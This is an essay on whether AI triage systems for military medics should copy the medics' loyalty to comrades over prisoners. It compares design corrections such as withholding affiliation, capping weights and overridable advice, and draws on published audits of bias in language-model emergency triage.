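The weight is a bonus added to a patient's score for their connection to the medic. Without it, each casualty's score is their gain from going first: 0.60 for A (the prisoner) and D (the allied soldier), 0.40 for B (the rifleman) and 0.02 for C (the drone operator). B overtakes A once the weight for the medic's own unit exceeds 0.20. Any positive weight for allies puts D ahead of A.

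Suppose a medic's choices imply a weight of 0.30 for the unit and 0.05 for everyone else on the medic's side. A system that copies the medic in full gives B 0.70, D 0.65, A 0.60 and C 0.07.

| Design | Order of treatment | Expected survivors, by who goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Full copying | B, D, A, C | 2.27 |
| Rank by benefit, with affiliation withheld | A and D in random order, then B, C | 2.47 |
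| Personal settings only among ties | D, A, B, C | 2.47 |
| Weights capped at 0.10 | D, A, B, C | 2.47 |
| Impartial advice that the medic may override | A and D in random order, then B, C; or B, D, A, C after an override | 2.47 or 2.27 |
| Showing medics their own pattern | B, D, A, C, unless the medic changes | 2.27 or 2.47 |

An added weight is a crude model of loyalty. If the unit's weight were 0.60, a comrade with a wound as light as C's would score 0.62 and go before the prisoner. Multiplying comrades' gains by 1.6 would also put B ahead of A, at 0.64, but would raise the lightly wounded comrade only to 0.032. A developer who had tested the medic only on serious wounds could not tell which formula fitted better, and might choose the added weight and build a system that treats a scratch before a haemorrhage.

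### Withholding the patient's side

The most direct correction is to delete affiliation from the information the model receives. The best evidence on whether this works comes from counterfactual audits of civilian emergency triage, in which researchers change a patient's group or background, keep the medical facts the same, and check whether a language model changes the patient's priority. None of the audits compared comrades with prisoners, so they test the method but not its use in military triage.

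In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used American hospital records to build 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five models rated each patient's urgency on a five-level scale. The researchers then tested two changes separately: telling the models to ignore demographics, and removing the patient's name, age and gender. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the two patients received different ratings.

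| Model | No correction | Told to ignore demographics | Name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9 | 38.1 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7 | 34.3 | 13.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8 | 48.9 | 63.5 |

Instructions were a poor remedy. They left Gemini's rate unchanged and roughly tripled or quadrupled the rates for Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano, so an army could not assume that a model told to ignore uniforms would ignore them.

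In the last column, name, age and gender are gone, so the two descriptions in a pair should be identical, and the remaining differences probably reflect inconsistent answers rather than bias. Gemini's 0.5% is close to the 0.4% Young and Matthews found when they gave it the same description twice, so withholding these details worked almost completely for Gemini. DeepSeek still changed its answer often, but it rated the woman and the man as less urgent equally often. Before the correction, it had rated the woman as less urgent about twice as often as the man. Nemotron seems too erratic for triage, whatever its biases.

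Withholding information also has a medical downside. All five models' ratings matched the nurses' original ratings less closely once name, age and gender were removed, perhaps partly because age matters to triage. The drop was small for Gemini and large for Nemotron.

### Clues that reveal a patient's side

A model that never sees a group's label can still favour that group if other details stand in for the label. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such details, including language, job and means of transport. Zhang added a favourable or unfavourable version of each to 220 emergency records and asked GPT-4o mini to rate the patient's urgency. For three quarters of the details, the two versions produced significantly different ratings.

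Deleting race from the record would still leave white patients with an advantage, because other details can stand in for it. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severe illness, and in the hospital's records white patients were more likely to arrive that way than Black patients with equally urgent conditions. Zhang used only one older model and did not test this deletion, since the descriptions always included race. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being given patients' race.

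Battlefield records would contain many clues of this kind:

- **Language:** a note that the medic needed an interpreter, or a name in another alphabet.
- **Equipment:** the make of a tourniquet, or the type of body armour the patient wore.
- **The wound:** a bullet of the calibre the medic's own army uses, which suggests an enemy patient.
- **Records:** a known blood group and vaccination history, which an army has for its own soldiers but rarely for prisoners.
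- **Movement:** the pick-up point, the vehicle, or a request for a guard.

Several of these matter medically. A surgeon needs to know what kind of bullet caused a wound and how long a tourniquet has been on. Developers could keep the medical content and remove the rest, for example by recording "tourniquet applied 40 minutes ago" without the brand. They could also train a second model to predict each patient's side from the cleaned record. If its predictions were correct 95% of the time, withholding the label would have hidden very little.

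Another remedy is to let the model see the label but cancel its effect. Young and Matthews describe a version in which the model rates each patient twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and the system combines the two ratings. A military system could rate A and D each once as a prisoner and once as a comrade, then average each patient's ratings. The labels then could not cause two patients with identical wounds to be rated differently. The system would still have to change the clues along with the label, because a "comrade" who needs an interpreter and has a guard might not be rated like other comrades.

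The most serious objection to withholding affiliation from the model is that it can also hide unfair treatment from the army, because nobody can check whether prisoners wait longer without a record of who was a prisoner. The army can address this by recording affiliation in a separate log that auditors can read but the ranking software can't. Staff who arrange guards and transport could use the same log after the system has ranked the patients.

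Hiding patients' affiliations from a triage system does not by itself make it allocate care by need. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that 11 language models favoured justice over other medical values, but mostly treated it as equal shares rather than as giving more to those in greater need. In triage, such a model might split a scarce blood supply evenly between a patient who needs all of it and another who needs none. The system therefore also needs an explicit rule, such as ranking patients by medical benefit.

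### Partialities that nobody set

Even a system without an affiliation setting can react to facts that should not matter. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), Aljohani, Ho and colleagues tested ten models on 352 records from a children's emergency department. They added one phrase about the child's background or circumstances to each record and told the models to judge by clinical condition alone. They dropped one model whose answers changed from run to run. In the other nine, the added phrase changed the child's priority in 5% to 41% of cases. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not reliably steadier.

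Some of the phrases resemble battlefield clues. A note that the family needed an interpreter changed the rating in 25.9% of cases for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. But a note that they spoke English changed it in 19.0%, so much of the effect came from adding any phrase. The two notes differed more in how often they raised the child's urgency, which was 17.1% of cases with the interpreter note and 4.8% with the English one. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that nine other models, tested by Omar and colleagues, also sent patients labelled as Black or homeless to urgent care more often. Developers therefore can't assume that an uncorrected model would put prisoners last. It might give them too much priority, which would be unfair to everyone else.

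Aljohani and colleagues reduced the share of changed ratings from 16.0% to 5.3% by training Qwen2.5-7B on triage cases. The trained model raised the urgency of every child when the researchers added an active seizure, so it had not simply learned to ignore additions. However, a note about a busy night or weekend lowered the child's urgency in 10.5% of cases, which would be worrying in a mass-casualty event, when every hour is busy.

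Job titles can have even larger effects. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, Eunna Lee (2026) asked six recent models, 200 times each, whether the last sleeping bag after a disaster should go to a person with a stiff hand or one with ringing ears. Grok 4.5 chose the person with ringing ears 161 times. When that person was described as a student nurse and the other as a head nurse, it chose the head nurse all 200 times. Nobody had told the model to consider who would be more useful in a disaster, though one could defend its choice on those grounds.

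Job titles also affected how the models assigned blame. In one scenario, two people with the same eye injury blamed each other. All six models treated them as equally responsible when no job titles were given, but when one was described as a surgeon and the other as a painter, three of the models blamed the painter in 146 to 193 of 200 runs. A triage system could likewise favor patients on merit because of their rank or trade, even if it has no merit setting.

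Eunna Lee also tested whether such cues act like fixed weights, as they do in the score at the start of this section. In some models they did not. When neither person had a job title, Llama 3.3 always gave the sleeping bag to the one with a medical report. When the person with the report was a surgeon and the other a nurse, it did so only twice in 200 runs. Because the report's effect changed with the job titles, developers cannot measure a model's hidden partiality once and subtract it. This problem does not affect a formula that developers write themselves.

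An audit also has to test combinations of traits. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, rewrote each patient record in 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. One older model, Claude 3 Haiku, gave Native Hawaiian women an average urgency level of 2.17 and white men 2.78, where a lower number means more urgent. Differences between the sexes were often largest within particular racial groups. A military audit that changed only nationality could miss a bias against enemy irregulars, or against allied soldiers who speak no English.

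### Letting loyalty decide only ties

A developer could make medical benefit a fixed constraint and use the medic's preferences only to choose among patients who would benefit equally. In the example, the system would never rank the rifleman above the prisoner, but it would always rank the ally above the prisoner.

The limit on partiality works best outside the language model. The model estimates how much each patient would benefit, and a short program ranks patients by those estimates, using the medic's settings only to break ties. Adams and colleagues already separate the model's ratings from the formula that applies a personal target, so this would be a modest change to existing software.

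Estimates of gain rarely match exactly, so the program needs a margin within which it counts patients as tied. Comparing patients in pairs can then leave no one ranked first. Suppose the margin is 0.10, and a prisoner gains 0.60, an allied soldier 0.52 and a comrade 0.45. The comrade ties with the ally and wins on loyalty. The ally ties with the prisoner and also wins on loyalty. But the prisoner beats the comrade because he gains 0.15 more, so each patient loses to one of the others. The developer can avoid this by treating as tied only those patients within 0.10 of the highest gain. Here those are the prisoner and the ally, so the ally goes first on loyalty.

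Letting the medic's preference settle ties would probably be illegal, because prisoners would lose every tie. A defender could argue that a preference, unlike a random draw, is at least a reason to choose one patient over another.

The preference may not be very stable either. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) cites several studies in which people hesitated or changed their minds when choosing between kidney patients. A system that turned a hesitant medic's few answers into a fixed rule would be more decisive than the medic.

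### Capping the weight on loyalty

A cap lets loyalty count for more than a tie-break, but only up to a limit. If every weight lies between zero and the cap, choosing the patient with the highest score can never cost more expected survivors than the cap. For the chosen patient *i* and any other patient *j*, with gains *g* and weights *w*:

gᵢ + wᵢ ≥ gⱼ + wⱼ, so gⱼ − gᵢ ≤ wᵢ − wⱼ ≤ cap.

With a cap of 0.10 on the medic's weight, the rifleman scores at most 0.50 and stays behind the prisoner. A comrade who gained 0.52 could still rank above the prisoner if that weight reached the cap. Over 100 such choices, at most ten lives could be lost, although prisoners would probably bear most of the loss.

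A cap can be less partial than a tie margin of the same width. With a margin of 0.10, even a slight preference for comrades puts a comrade ahead of someone who would gain up to 0.10 more, whereas under a cap of 0.10, a medic whose weight is only 0.02 can move a comrade ahead of someone who would gain at most 0.02 more.

Someone who shares Gross's view of comradeship would want a higher cap. For these patients, any cap between 0.20 and 0.58 would let a strongly loyal medic treat the rifleman before the prisoner, but would never let a comrade with a wound as light as C's be treated before the prisoner.

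Telling the model to respect the cap would not be enough. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* tested 18 model configurations with seven instructions about how serious a missed emergency is compared with a needless referral, ranging from a hundred times less serious to a hundred times more. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed, and GPT-5-mini barely adjusted at its lowest reasoning setting. Without any instruction, the trade-off applied differed between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. The study's alternative is to take the model's probability and apply the decision rule outside the model, and an army could enforce a cap in the same way.

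The cap reliably limits losses only if the estimates are accurate, however. In the same study, models were good at ranking patients by risk, but most gave inaccurate probabilities. Suppose a system reports only half of each true gain, so that A appears to gain 0.30 and B 0.20. The order is still right, but a weight of 0.15 raises B to 0.35, above A. Choosing B then loses 0.20 expected survivors, which exceeds the army's cap of 0.15. Developers can correct consistent errors by comparing estimates with a sample of reviewed cases, though armies will have few such cases before a major war. The formula also cannot limit bias in the estimates, so if the model underestimates prisoners' gains, the weight is applied on top of that error.

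Even a cap that works perfectly is open to an objection of principle, because the law does not allow small amounts of favouritism. A prisoner who waits because partiality has a weight of 0.05 is still waiting for a forbidden reason. A cap makes sense as a way to limit harm if one already accepts partiality, but an army bound by the priority rule should set it at zero.

### Advice that the medic may override

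The system could instead recommend an impartial treatment order and let the medic depart from it, with a record of each departure. This keeps a person responsible at the bedside and lets the medic correct medical mistakes. For instance, the system's data might not show that a patient's wound has reopened.

The obvious weakness is that overrides can restore the bias, and a medic who overrides the system at every disagreement gets the same result as having no system. If medics override the advice to treat the rifleman first in 30 of 100 incidents like the example, the expected loss is 30 × 0.20 = 6 lives.

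Requiring medics to give a reason for overriding the ranking helps only a little, because "looked worse" fits almost any case. A better design would let the medic enter the medical fact the system was missing, then rank the patients again. If the order changes, the medic has corrected an error. If it doesn't, the medic can still override the ranking, but the record will show that the medical facts did not support the choice. To save time, the medic could press one button during treatment and explain later.

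Reviewers could also look for patterns across cases. Suppose the system has recommended treating comrades first as often as prisoners, and a medic has overridden it 20 times, 18 of them to move a comrade ahead of a prisoner. If overrides were equally likely to favour either side, 18 or more of the 20 would favour comrades only about once in 5,000 times. Few medics will override enough cases involving both comrades and prisoners for this test, but an army could pool results from a whole hospital.

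Medics can also defer too much to the AI. *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier research in which people kept some trust in an AI teammate after it recommended something unethical. If hidden clues biased the AI's recommended order, a deferential medic would carry out that bias, and the signature on the record would make it look as if a human had made the decision.

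Their own experiment, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, compared ways of sharing triage between people and an AI agent. Twenty-one people without medical training played doctors in a pandemic, with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. They first worked alone. Then, in random order, they received advice from the agent, split the patients with it, and gave it instructions and let it triage everyone. A medical expert had judged in advance which decisions followed the ethical guidelines.

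Participants followed the guidelines most often when they divided the patients with the agent, and next most often when it advised them. Adherence was lowest when participants worked alone or left everything to the agent, and those two conditions did not differ significantly. Everyone worked alone first, so practice could explain part of the improvement over that round. The other rounds came in random order, so practice could not explain why leaving everything to the agent did worse than advice or divided work.

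The experiment also measured control in three ways: whether people felt in control, whether decisions followed the guidelines, and whether decisions matched their personal values. When the agent decided everything, participants did not feel significantly less in control, even though decisions followed the guidelines less often. An army therefore should not treat medics' confidence as proof that they control a system. To test their control, it would have to plant errors in exercises and count how many the medics caught.

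To fit agents to their users, Van den Bosch and colleagues asked participants how age, gender, marital status and profession should affect priority, and loaded each person's answers into their agent for the divided and autonomous rounds. The final decisions showed no measurable link to those values in any round. The sample was small, and the researchers suspect that a questionnaire doesn't capture the emotion of real choices. Still, the agents improved compliance with the guidelines, and there was no sign that copying personal values contributed.

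Another way to limit loyalty is to divide the work. A medic could decide between patients from the same side, where loyalty to a nation has no effect, and leave choices between comrades and prisoners to an impartial system. The medic would lose some control over the cases that cause the most moral concern, but nobody would have to choose against a friend, and the medic could still report a medical error before the system's order took effect.

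### Showing medics their own pattern

The lightest correction leaves every decision to the medic and shows them, before or after a mission, how their choices differ from those based on medical need. The researchers' questionnaires already collect most of the data this requires. Instead of using the answers to set up a system, the researchers could use them to give the medic feedback, such as "In 20 cases where the stranger would have gained more, you chose the comrade 17 times."

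A language model can do something similar with hospital records. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a "bias mirror", a model trained to copy the triage decisions of nurses in Bordeaux. The researchers then changed only the patient's sex in more than 72,000 records. The female version of a patient was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to receive a less urgent rating. With American data the gap was 2.2 points. Retraining the model on records without sex markers removed the gap, so in this case the bias depended on those markers.

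Copying human partiality is useful here because the copy is never used to treat anyone. It is limited as evidence, however, because the study measured patterns in written records, not what nurses did at the bedside. Detecting a one-point difference also takes tens of thousands of records, more than any individual medic has. A few dozen test cases would reveal a strong preference for comrades but not a slight one.

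Feedback would also change only medics who are unaware of their partiality, not those who are committed to it. Under stress, even a medic who had resolved to be impartial might return to the old habit. None of the audits tested whether feedback improves later decisions, so an army would need to check by repeating the test cases months afterwards, preferably in a realistic exercise.
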